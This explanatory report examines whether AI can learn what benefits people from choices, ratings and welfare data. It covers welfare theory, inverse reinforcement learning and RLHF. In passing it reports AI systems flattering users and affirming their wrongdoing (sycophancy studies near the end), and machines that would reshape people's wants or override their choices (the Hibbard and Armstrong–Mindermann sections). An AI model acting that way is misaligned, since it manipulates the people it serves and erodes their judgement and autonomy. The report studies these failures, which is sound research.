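# Whether AI can learn from data what benefits people, and what is lost by leaving that judgement to machines

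## What the question asks and where it came from

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that advise people or act for them need a way to tell which outcomes are good for those people. Developers can write rules for this by hand or have a system learn it from data about human beings. Learning from data raises two questions. The first is whether the data alone can show what benefits people, or whether someone has to add a judgement about value first. The second is what people would give up by handing that judgement to a machine, even one that was usually right. Philosophers, engineers and political theorists were arguing over both questions well before chatbots became common.

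Judging what benefits someone can be hard even in a small domestic case. In *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, Keiper and Schulman (2011) imagined a busy couple who leave a robot to look after their young children. One child asks for a bowl of ice cream. The robot must do what people ask without causing involuntary pain, death, bodily alteration or violation of their personal environment, a rule Keiper and Schulman took from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under that rule, the child gets the ice cream. But foods high in fat and sugar carry health risks, and a diet with too little fat is also risky for children. The best choice may also depend on whether the child has already eaten dinner, or is terribly sad and nothing else will help. If the child starts eating without permission, the robot has to decide whether to step in and how much force to use. A request to climb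 a tree is harder still, because the physical risk may be part of what makes climbing good for a child.

The case combines three questions, about prediction, the standard and delegation. The prediction question is what will happen, such as whether the ice cream will spoil the child's appetite, lift the child's mood or start a habit. More data and better models help answer it. The question about the standard is what counts as good for the child, such as whether comfort this afternoon is worth a slightly worse diet. Two people who agree on every forecast can still disagree about that. The delegation question is who should decide. A robot with excellent forecasts and a sound standard might still be the wrong one to decide, because the parents have authority over the child's upbringing and the child will eventually have to learn to make choices about ice cream without supervision.

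Developers give a learning system data, meaning a very large number of examples, and an objective, which scores how good each output is, rather than writing out the steps the system follows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes deep learning as the basis of today's general-purpose systems. In deep learning, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside a network (its "weights") when the network makes mistakes, so that it does better on the objective. The finished system then applies the patterns it has learned to cases outside its examples, which is called generalisation. Developers of chatbots usually add a stage in which they reward answers that fit human preferences and penalise answers that do not.

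Suppose a company trains a babysitting system on records of a hundred thousand afternoons. If the objective is to keep children from crying, the system will become good at preventing crying. If the objective is a healthy weight at the age of ten, it will learn different behaviour from the same records. The records give no reason to prefer one objective over the other. Whoever chooses supplies a bridge premise, a value assumption needed to get from the facts to a conclusion about what is good. Generalisation raises the same problem. A system trained only on questions about ice cream will extend some pattern to tree-climbing, and whether it extends the right one depends on what made its earlier answers right.

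### What "good for the child" could mean

Philosophers use "welfare" and "well-being" for how well a person's life goes for that person, and this report uses the two words interchangeably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* limits the idea to what is ultimately good for someone, not what is merely useful for getting something else. Health is plausibly part of well-being, but not all of it. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit sorted theories of welfare into three types. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader classification, but Parfit's remains the standard one.

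On hedonistic theories, welfare consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known early modern defender of this view, measured a pleasure by its duration and intensity. On this view, the ice cream is good for the person who eats it so long as it does not bring more discomfort later. The usual objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give people any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives. A user could have the experience of writing a great novel without writing anything. Many people think that plugging in would be a mistake even from a selfish point of view. If they are right, something besides experience matters to welfare. Hedonists can reply that this reaction relies on intuitions about what is good for us, which may be mistaken.

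Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. A would-be novelist on the machine does not get what they want. These theories became dominant largely through economics. Pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, but choices can be observed, and economists came to treat them as revealing preferences. However, people can want things that are bad for them, or want things only because they know nothing else. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of an orphan who grew up in a monastery, has no conception of life as a cook or a gardener, and so chooses to remain a monk. One version of the theory therefore counts only the desires a person would have if fully informed. This is awkward to apply to children, because a five-year-old who fully understood nutrition and their own future would hardly be the same child. Some philosophers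 have argued for separate theories of welfare for adults and children.

According to objective list theories, certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. A parent who refuses a child ice cream for the sake of the child's health, despite the child's loud protests, is reasoning somewhat like this. Critics call such lists elitist. One reply is a hybrid view, on which the listed things are good for a person only if that person also enjoys or wants them.

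According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, choosing among all three theories requires reflective judgement, even if a theory draws on empirical evidence. A developer who trains an AI system on people's choices has leaned towards a desire theory, and one who trains it on reported moods has leaned towards hedonism, whether or not they have thought about it. This often does little harm, because the theories agree in a wide range of ordinary cases. Most people enjoy friendship, want it, and would include it in a list of things that are good for a person. The theories differ when desires are ill-informed, or when somebody has the power to change what a person feels or wants.

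Welfare also differs from moral value, which is what makes an outcome or an act better or right all things considered. Giving money to a charity may be morally good, and good for the people it reaches, but it may or may not be good for the giver. If the last of the ice cream was promised to the child's sister, giving it to the child might raise the child's welfare and still be unfair. Welfarists believe that well-being is the only ultimate value, so even fairness must matter through its connection with well-being. Others deny this. A theory of welfare also doesn't settle who should decide. Someone can consistently believe that knowledge is good for everybody, whether or not they want it, and that nobody may force it on an adult.

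### The dispute over Friendly AI

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) made an early and unusually detailed proposal for a machine that would learn a standard. He used "friendly" to mean roughly what most people would call benevolent. He did not try to list every friendly act, and thought it more important to build a system that could learn what friendliness is and correct its own mistakes about it. In principle, the programmers might need no formal theory of the good. They would answer the system's questions about hypothetical and real decisions, and the system would generalise from the answers and check its generalisations by asking for the programmers' reasons.

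Yudkowsky's design treats a programmer's statements as evidence. The system holds a set of hypotheses about friendliness, and each statement makes some of them more probable. In his simplest example, a programmer types "You have been Fierndly" and then corrects the typo. From such corrections, the system can form a model in which the programmer's intention produces the keystrokes but may not match them. Later it would learn to spot when the programmer had a fact wrong, and later still, when the programmer had reasoned badly.

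Data could settle some moral disputes in which both sides already share a standard. Yudkowsky described a planet where two factions fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side produces fewer, so a traffic system that measures this can satisfy both.

A rival idea from the same year judged benefit by people's condition instead of their answers. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed machines that would learn to recognise long-term life satisfaction in humans and would value it. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, warned that an AI trained on making humans smile might end up with a goal it could meet by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard rejected that criticism as applied to the 2001 proposal but later found a different fault in the proposal. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001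 VisFiles Column*, conceded that such a machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. The machine could do this while measuring satisfaction with perfect accuracy, and the proposal gave no grounds for objecting to satisfaction produced in that way.

A decade after Yudkowsky's text, the political scientist Charles Rubin attacked the whole enterprise in *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility* (2011). He asked why anyone should expect programmers to be good moral teachers. He argued that machines that learn morality from them would take on the same confusion and disagreement that made people want moral machines in the first place, and would decide faster than we do but no better. Rubin also thought the plan was circular, because if only outward behaviour matters, somebody must already know which behaviour to classify as friendly, and Yudkowsky had hoped to leave that open.

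This challenge is fair, but it does not describe the proposal quite fairly. Rubin quotes the remark that a system might learn without a formal theory, but omits the next point, that in practice this "will never happen" because any competent designer would have strong ideas about what friendliness involves. Yudkowsky had also foreseen the charge of bias, and answered "Absolutely nobody!" to the question of who was to decide what friendliness is. A mature system would give its programmers' morality no more weight than anyone else's and would base its standard on what nearly all humans share. If everyone's preferences were combined, the selfish ones would largely cancel out, since each favours a different person, and the altruistic ones would add up. Suppose one child demands a whole candy bar and another proposes that they each take half. The fair answer is half each, rather than a compromise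 that gives the first child three-quarters, because almost everyone recognises half as fair.

Part of Rubin's objection seems to survive. A pupil can certainly outgrow a teacher's factual errors, because the pupil can check them against the world. In Yudkowsky's scheme, errors of value can be checked only against the agreement of other people and the coherence of the system's own principles. But it is itself a bridge premise that these are the right checks, and another that a large majority settles what is fair. These premises may be good ones, but they would have come from the designers, not from the system's data.

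Rubin also worried about a machine that really did judge better than we do. Some of its decisions would look wrong to us, as a parent's decisions look wrong to a child, and we could not easily tell whether a given one was a mistake or was wise for reasons we couldn't understand. Rubin thought people would have every incentive to defer. The essay cites *R.U.R.*, the 1921 play by Karel Čapek that gave us the word "robot", in which a factory director sets out to free humanity from work and leaves it wholly dependent on his machines. Rubin asked whether any good can come of making robots more responsible so that people can be less so. The robots in the play kill nearly everyone, but the argument does not depend on that. The better such machines work, the more we rely on them, which makes it harder to see what is left for us to do. The play illustrates the worry but is not evidence for it, and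 Rubin allowed that things need not end so badly. Researchers can test whether people do lose the habit of judging for themselves.

In their reply to Rubin's essay, Keiper and Schulman mainly added that calculating the best outcome requires certainty and consensus about how to value outcomes, which moral inquiry debates, as well as great powers of prediction. A list of things to avoid, such as pain and death, gives no guidance when every available act brings about one of them. Keiper and Schulman imagined an armed robot that sees one person about to shoot another. The right response changes if the gunman is a police officer, and again if the intended victim is a threat to others. Knowing these facts helps only someone who already has a view about how they should affect the decision.

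They went further and said that we would have to solve all of ethics before we could guarantee that a robot would behave ethically. That is a much higher standard than parents set for babysitters, whom they expect to have decent judgement and to telephone when in doubt. But a trained system's mistakes could affect far more people than a babysitter's, because a single system may answer the same question for millions of households.

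### From thought experiment to ordinary use

In 2011 the friendly robot was speculation about machines of the distant future. Now very large numbers of people bring decisions about their own lives to AI systems. About 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, according to an internal OpenAI document described in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026). A system that answers someone wondering whether to leave a job or a marriage already applies some standard of what is good for that person, and much of that standard came from its training data. Four kinds of data could supply such a standard: the choices people make, the ratings they give to AI answers, measurements of how their lives go, and their verdicts on moral questions.

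## Inferring what is good for people from their choices

People's choices are the easiest evidence to collect about what they want. Shops, phones and cars already record an enormous number of them, without anyone filling in a questionnaire. Economists call inferring people's wants from their choices revealed preference. Computer scientists have a more general method, inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer writes a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, and the system searches for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

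A system that copies what people do will also copy their mistakes. If a driver always misses the same turning, a system that imitates the driver will miss it too. *What is ambitious value learning?*, a post from a series on the subject, describes a larger hope of learning what people care about and then pursuing it more capably than they can themselves. To do that, a system has to tell which of a person's acts serve their aims and which are mistakes, and most of the difficulty in learning from choices comes from making that distinction.

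### From behaviour to a reward function

The system starts with a record of what a person did and what else they could have done. It also needs a planner, which is a model of how that person turns aims into actions, including the mistakes they make. It then searches for a reward function that would produce the recorded behaviour when fed through the planner.

The planner in the first work on the method, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000, was perfect: the person always does what is best by their own lights. Real people have off days, so later researchers mostly adopted a more forgiving planner, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, recount. Under this noisy-choice rule, a person usually takes the option with the higher reward, and is more reliable when the difference is large:

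ln(P(A) / P(B)) = b(R_A − R_B)

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of choosing A and B, so the left side is the log odds of A over B. R_A and R_B are the rewards, and b stands for how rational the person is. With a very high b, the person almost never picks the worse option. At zero they might as well toss a coin, and below zero they lean towards whatever is worse for them. (Developers use the same rule to turn people's ratings of chatbot answers into scores.)

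Suppose someone takes dessert on 7 nights out of 10. The odds are 7 to 3, and ln(7/3) is about 0.85, so b times the reward difference between dessert and no dessert is about 0.85. The record determines this product, but not b or the reward difference separately. This matters if the system does the person's shopping and a new test result, which the person has not seen yet, shows that dessert is now riskier for them. The system estimates that the added health risk lowers the reward of dessert by 3 units, based on the person's careful past medical decisions, for which it assumes b is 1.

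| Assumed b for dessert | Inferred reward difference | What it implies | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | A mild liking | Leaves dessert off the list |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | A strong liking | Buys dessert despite the risk |
| −1 | −0.85 | An aversion | Leaves dessert off, and would have done so before the test |

All three rows of the table fit the record equally well, since each predicts dessert on 7 nights in 10. The difference between rewards of 1 and 0.1 matters because people may well take more care over medical tests than over dessert. If b were the same in everything the person did, that difference would be harmless, because multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the ranking of options. The minus sign matters in any case, because it reverses the ranking. A thousand more evenings would give a more precise estimate of the 7 in 10 but would not rule out any of the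 rows, so the reward is not identifiable from these data.

### Why more data and simpler theories do not help

Armstrong and Mindermann showed how general this problem is. They considered the easiest case for the learner, in which it is given the person's policy, π, a complete description of what the person would do in every situation. They modelled the person as a reward function R and a planner p that together produce the policy, so p(R) = π. They then proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Their one-line proof uses a planner that ignores its reward function and always outputs π, so the same behaviour is consistent with loving dessert, hating it or caring only about stamps.

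The same behaviour can be explained by different combinations of planner and reward function, and behaviour alone rules out no reward function. A system that infers the wrong one could do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann used an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the system does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its conduct at least half as bad as the worst it could have done.

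A planner that ignores what the person wants looks like a contrived explanation of their behaviour. Scientists often meet contrived explanations, and they usually reject them using Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that this rule does not work here. They measured the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate it, and found that three absurd pairs, which they call degenerate, are among the simplest.

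One account treats the person as perfectly rational. Whatever they do earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, so if they had dessert on Monday and skipped it on Tuesday, both choices were right. A system that accepted this account would never find a mistake to help with. Another account treats the person as perfectly anti-rational, always doing the worst thing available, so a system trying to help would work against their every choice. The last account treats the person as indifferent. The reward is zero everywhere, the planner produces the behaviour regardless, and a system serving this person could do anything.

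These accounts are short because each degenerate pair adds only a line or two of code to a description of the behaviour. No pair that fits the behaviour can be much shorter than that description, since running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour. An account that most people would recognise as true has to contain a good deal more. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of these people would have to state how large each such distortion is, which means knowing what they would have paid without it.

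The paper presents this last step as a conjecture. It cites the variety of human judgements about what is rational and the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple theory of rationality, though someone may yet find one. The results also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could always invent a language in which the true account is the shortest. But part of the argument holds even if the conjecture is false. If we put a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward in the true pair, the new pair predicts the same behaviour and is almost exactly as simple, but it reverses everything the person wants. We therefore cannot tell a person's aims from their exact opposite by preferring simple explanations.

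In physics, it does no harm if two theories make the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the two authors, describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Nobody could refute it, but an engineer could build the same satellite using either theory. Two accounts of a person's preferences may also make identical predictions, but a machine will act very differently depending on which one it uses. In an example from a comment on the post, one system infers that a man who drinks coffee every morning would rather not, and helps him cut down. Another infers from the fact that people who try heroin go on to want it that he is making a mistake by not trying it.

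Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that a system needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that nobody can deduce from observation. They compared this to David Hume's point that one cannot get from what is to what ought to be without an extra premise. In this report's terms, a decision about which conduct counts as a mistake is a bridge premise. Inverse reinforcement learning still works well on many well-specified problems, and they hoped that a few minimal assumptions would suffice, given enough data.

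### Shared assumptions, speech and staying uncertain

That hope has some basis, because people constantly make such judgements about each other. A friend who watches someone order pudding, groan and push the plate away can usually tell what went wrong, and other friends would agree. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. A developer could try to write those down. One candidate is that people's choices mostly lean towards what they want, so that b is above zero. That assumption removes the aversion from the dessert table, but it is wrong about some people, such as a compulsive eater who hates every mouthful.

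Researchers have also tried richer planners. Owain Evans and colleagues gave theirs specific biases, such as giving too much weight to the immediate future, and inferred the bias and the preferences together. Suppose a diner books a table in the afternoon and asks the restaurant not to bring a dessert menu, then orders dessert when the trolley comes round. A planner with a bias towards the present can explain this, but calling it a bias assumes that the earlier request reflects what the diner really wants. One could just as well explain the same record by treating the request as the error and the dessert order as the true preference.

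People only partly agree about such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite work on the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The assumptions that nearly everyone shares may be enough to rule out a perfectly anti-rational person, but not enough to settle whether the diner's afternoon or evening preference reflects what the diner really wants.

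An obvious alternative is to ask the diner. People say what they want, explain themselves and express regret, and all of this is good evidence. But answering a question is also behaviour, so interpreting the answer requires a planner too. In the discussion beneath *What is ambitious value learning?*, a commenter suggests learning first from how people say they want their lives to go. The post's author replies that this builds in a model of human error, on which anything people do may be mistaken except what they say about how they want to live. The author thinks this model is better than most and could work, but it could also be wrong. For instance, people say they want to be free from manipulation, but might have been better off if they had let an AI argue with them about what they care about. The commenter accepts the point and admits to being almost certainly mistaken about some of this.

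Using regret as evidence needs the same kind of assumption. If a diner regrets eating cheesecake on Sunday and regrets refusing it on Monday, the system has two conflicting pieces of evidence and no rule for choosing between them. People do have rough rules, such as trusting regret more when it lasts or when the person is rested and sober. These rules seem sensible to me, but they are views about when a person's judgement deserves trust, and a record of when people felt regret does not contain them.

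Examining how a person's brain reaches a decision may help where their words do not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, and Bob is betting as if he had one of the few that beat it. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that Bob is probably bluffing. Or perhaps she is fond of Bob, wants him to win, and has concluded from his confidence that he will. These opposite aims lead to the same call. Someone who could read the procedure in Alice's brain would see whether she was estimating from the cards or from Bob's manner. But this works only if the reader knows what each part of the procedure represents, and the brain does not label those parts.

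Russell later took a different approach, in which the machine's only aim is to realise human preferences. It starts out uncertain what they are, learns about them from human behaviour, and never has to be sure. Russell and colleagues introduced the formal version, the assistance game, in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a machine receive the same reward but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has a reason to watch, to ask before acting and to accept correction. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a machine trained in this way learns through imitation and teaching without an explicit account of what a particular value means.

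Uncertainty makes a system more careful, but the dessert case shows its limits. Suppose the shopping system starts with a 60 percent probability on the mild liking, 30 percent on the strong liking and 10 percent on the aversion. The average reward from dessert is about 2.97 units, just below the 3 units of harm to health, so the system leaves dessert off the list. If one percentage point moves from the mild liking to the strong one, the average rises to 3.04 and the system buys dessert. All three hypotheses predict the same dinners, so watching more of them will never change the probabilities. The system's decision therefore depends on the starting probabilities its designers choose.

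Questions help only if the hypotheses predict different answers. If the designers assume that people who dislike dessert generally say so, one question removes most of the doubt. But someone who always acted against their own aims would also answer wrongly. Nobody seriously thinks such a person exists, and it is reasonable to rule them out, but the system cannot do so from its data, however many questions it asks.

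In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant serving a person who makes mistakes can often expect a higher reward if it overrides that person's choices. It might do even better by giving the person new wants that are easy to satisfy, provided it assigns some small probability to those having been the person's real wants all along. Hibbard found a similar fault in a machine built to value human satisfaction. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their mathematics does not yet account for "self-determination", so an objection to being overridden would have to come from outside it.

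### What learners have achieved in simulated worlds

Recent experiments show how well the method works once researchers supply the missing assumptions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated drivers on 714 segments of Shanghai's road network. Each driver chose routes by a weighted sum of three values: sustainability (low fuel use), comfort and efficiency (short travel time). The system first used comparisons between pairs of trips to learn what each value meant on these roads. To infer each driver's weights, it then guessed them, predicted how a driver with those weights would travel, compared the prediction with the driver's actual use of each road, adjusted the guess and repeated the process.

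The learned drivers took the same routes as the originals, apart from ties between equally good routes, but some of their weights were wrong. One driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, while the system inferred weights of about 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so a driver who wants to save time can appear to value sustainability a little. This error arose even though the planner was correct, and it is the easier kind to fix, because roads on which saving fuel and saving time conflict could separate the two values. In a second simulated world, where firefighters balanced professional practice against saving lives at any cost, the system recovered the weights almost exactly.

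A companion study, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), extends this from individuals to groups. It simulated 15 firefighters and, in another environment, 28 drivers, and used an algorithm to sort each population into clusters with similar priorities. The clusters reproduced about 97 percent of the firefighters' preferences between courses of action and about 91 percent of the drivers'. For a society with diverse values, such clusters are more attractive than a single average.

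The experiments all used settings that removed the hardest problem. The researchers gave the simulated agents fixed weights, named the values and supplied the correct meaning of each one. For the individual drivers and firefighters, the system worked from complete policies, which no one has for a human being. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also assumed that members of a society nearly agree on what each value means and differ only in how much they care about it. The group has tested a related method on real data about one-off choices, but not yet on long sequences of real decisions. The experiments show that a system can recover priorities from behaviour when it already has a good account of how priorities produce behaviour.

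### Where choice and benefit part company

Even a perfect planner would reveal only what a person wants, which on many theories of welfare differs from what is good for them. For instance, people may want little because they have learned to expect little. Social media offers evidence of a gap at an earlier stage, between what people choose and what they say they want, because its ranking systems already make crude inferences from behaviour, treating a click, a reply or a long look as a sign that the user wants to see something.

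Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested that assumption on Twitter, now X, in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that the platform's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then went through the tweets in random order and asked whether the user wanted to be shown tweets like each one. Overall, users rated the engagement-ranked tweets very slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the engagement-ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets from the most recent set, and the engagement-ranked ones expressed much more anger. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform.

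The gap is modest, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general. Stated preferences were not an obviously better guide to benefit either. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but mostly because tweets from users' political opponents disappeared. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. People may sincerely want a feed that favours their own side without being better off for it.

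A later study suggests that X's feed algorithm amplifies values that, on average, run slightly against those its users say they hold. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the stated values of 715 American users with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, compared with −0.15 for the values that the algorithm amplified. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

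Likes and reposts agreed with people's stated values. Replies agreed much less, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their stated values, apparently because people reply to argue. According to published code that Epstein and colleagues cite, the platform weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If their explanation is right, the algorithm relies on a wrong model of how people's values lead to their actions, because it treats an angry reply as a request for more. They have not tested that explanation causally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

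A better model of human error might close the gap in these cases, but other cases do not depend on error. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) studied more than 1,000 American college students and their use of TikTok and Instagram. They first asked students how much they would have to be paid to give up an account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. Real offers depended on the answers, so students had a reason to be honest. TikTok users wanted $55 on average and Instagram users $47. By the usual reading of revealed preference, both products benefit the people who use them.

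The researchers then asked students about deactivating their accounts together with all the other participating students at their university. In this case, the average TikTok user would have paid $24 to make it happen, and the average Instagram user $6. About 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would have preferred that the platform not exist, even though they used it.

Bursztyn and colleagues attribute this to the questions' different baselines. The first question compares being on TikTok with being off it while one's friends are still there. The second compares a campus that has TikTok with a campus that doesn't. The gap between the two answers, $79 for the average TikTok user, is the cost of being the one left out. A rational student can therefore join, stay, and be worse off than if the platform had never appeared. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn,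 Handel and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the same experiment, reports that fear of missing out was the most common reason people gave for continuing to use a platform they wished they could switch off for everyone. The researchers found no such trap with navigation apps, which they used as a comparison.

There are reasons to be cautious about the dollar figures. Students are not typical users, and many doubted that the mass deactivation would happen, although those who thought it more likely put an even lower value on the platforms. The simpler survey question also gave a different result for TikTok. Only 33 percent of its users said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57 percent of Instagram's. The main analysis left out respondents who regretted their answers, which is a small assumption about when people's choices count, but including them did not change the findings.

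This evidence against inferring what benefits people from their choices also consists of choices. The students revealed the trap when somebody offered them the chance to leave together, which they don't have in ordinary life. A system that learned from their phones would have recorded hours of willing use every day and no sign of that preference, because no student could act on it alone. To find it, the researchers had to suspect that the available options were the problem, and then decide that the choice students would make together measured their welfare better than the one they made separately every day.

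## Learning from people's ratings of AI answers

The students who wanted TikTok gone could say so when asked, and collecting ratings is another way to ask people what they prefer. A developer shows a person two answers to the same question and records which one the person prefers, so the developer doesn't have to guess what a click meant or what the alternatives were. But people usually rate an answer right after reading it, before they act on it, and it may take months to find out whether advice was any good.

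### From comparisons to a score

Training on ratings usually takes three steps. First, people compare pairs of answers. The developer then trains a second network, called a preference model, to score each answer so that the scores predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to write answers that the preference model scores highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

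The usual rule for turning comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. This is the noisy-choice rule from the dessert example with b set to 1. If the scores are equal, each answer wins half the time. If A scores 1 point higher, it wins about 73 percent of the comparisons, and if it scores 3 points higher, it wins about 95 percent.

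In an invented example, a woman asks a chatbot whether she was right to stop speaking to a friend who forgot her birthday. Answer A says she deserves better friends. Answer B says the friend may have had a bad month and suggests ringing her. Out of 100 raters, 60 prefer A and 40 prefer B. A therefore scores about 0.41 higher than B, which is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(60/40).

The calculation uses nothing else about the raters. A's lead would be the same if every rater who followed its advice later lost a friend, or if the 60 barely cared which answer they got and the other 40 thought A was dreadful. Only the difference between the scores counts, so A can beat B even when both answers are bad.

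*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) showed that a modest lead can grow a great deal in the last step. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than is warranted. Standard RLHF rewards the chatbot for high-scoring answers and penalizes it for straying from the system it started as. The ideal result multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The number β sets how hard the training pushes for a high score.

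Suppose the chatbot starts out giving the woman answers A and B equally often. With β at 1, it ends up giving A 60 percent of the time, which matches the raters. With β at 5, it gives A 88 percent of the time, and with β at 10, 98 percent, even though 40 raters in 100 did not prefer A. The starting point also matters. With β at 5, a chatbot that began by giving A 1 percent of the time would end up giving it only about 7 percent of the time.

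Shapira and colleagues also derived a penalty on agreeing with users' false beliefs, the smallest correction that stops training from making sycophancy worse. To apply it, someone has to mark which beliefs are false. That is feasible for arithmetic, but nobody can look up whether the woman was right about her friend.

### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied questions much like hers. They gave 11 leading models 11,587 questions and statements, and measured how often the replies affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, which seems to mean percentage points, not a ratio. On general advice questions, people affirmed the action 39 percent of the time and the models averaged 48 points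 more. The models ranged from 38 to 55 points above the human figure, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

A harder test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong. The models still affirmed the writer's actions in 51 percent of cases, ranging from 18 percent for Gemini to 79 percent for Qwen. One user had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the user's intention to clean up commendable and the lack of bins unfortunate. The models also affirmed 47 percent of statements describing harmful conduct, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

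Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In studies 2a and 2b, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions. In study 3, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model in an eight-turn live chat. The table gives the effect of the sycophantic version compared with the non-sycophantic one, in points on a seven-point scale, with percentage changes where the paper reports them for each experiment.

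| Outcome | Study 2a (804 people) | Study 2b (801 people) | Study 3 (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 (62%) | +1.55 (43%) | +1.03 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 (−28%) | −1.04 (−21%) | −0.49 (−10%) |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In studies 2a and 3, people also trusted the sycophantic adviser more, by 6 to 8 percent for its competence and 6 to 9 percent for its integrity. When participants wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read flattering ones. A warmer or more mechanical style made no significant difference to people's belief that they were in the right or their willingness to repair the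 relationship. Telling them that the reply came from an AI system rather than a person also made no significant difference to either, although they trusted the supposed AI system less and rated its answers lower. The flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain their effects.

A preference model trained on these participants' ratings would therefore have favoured the answers that left them less willing to apologise. But the experiments measured intentions on the day, and nobody checked whether the participants later made up with anyone. Cheng and colleagues used Reddit users' judgements as the standard of wrongdoing, although the prevalence results held up when they used paid online workers as the baseline instead. In study 3, nobody judged who was at fault in the real conflicts. Some of those participants may have been in the right, so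 it is not obvious that they should have been more willing to apologise.

The experiments also had no neutral group. Every participant met either approval or disapproval, so the results cannot separate how much flattery raised people's confidence from how much criticism lowered it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include a group that had no chat. They gave 1,500 people tasks from economics, such as dividing money with a stranger or choosing investments, and asked them before any chat which way they were leaning. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63 percent more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than similar people who had not chatted. Where a task had a correct answer, chatting also made people slightly more accurate.

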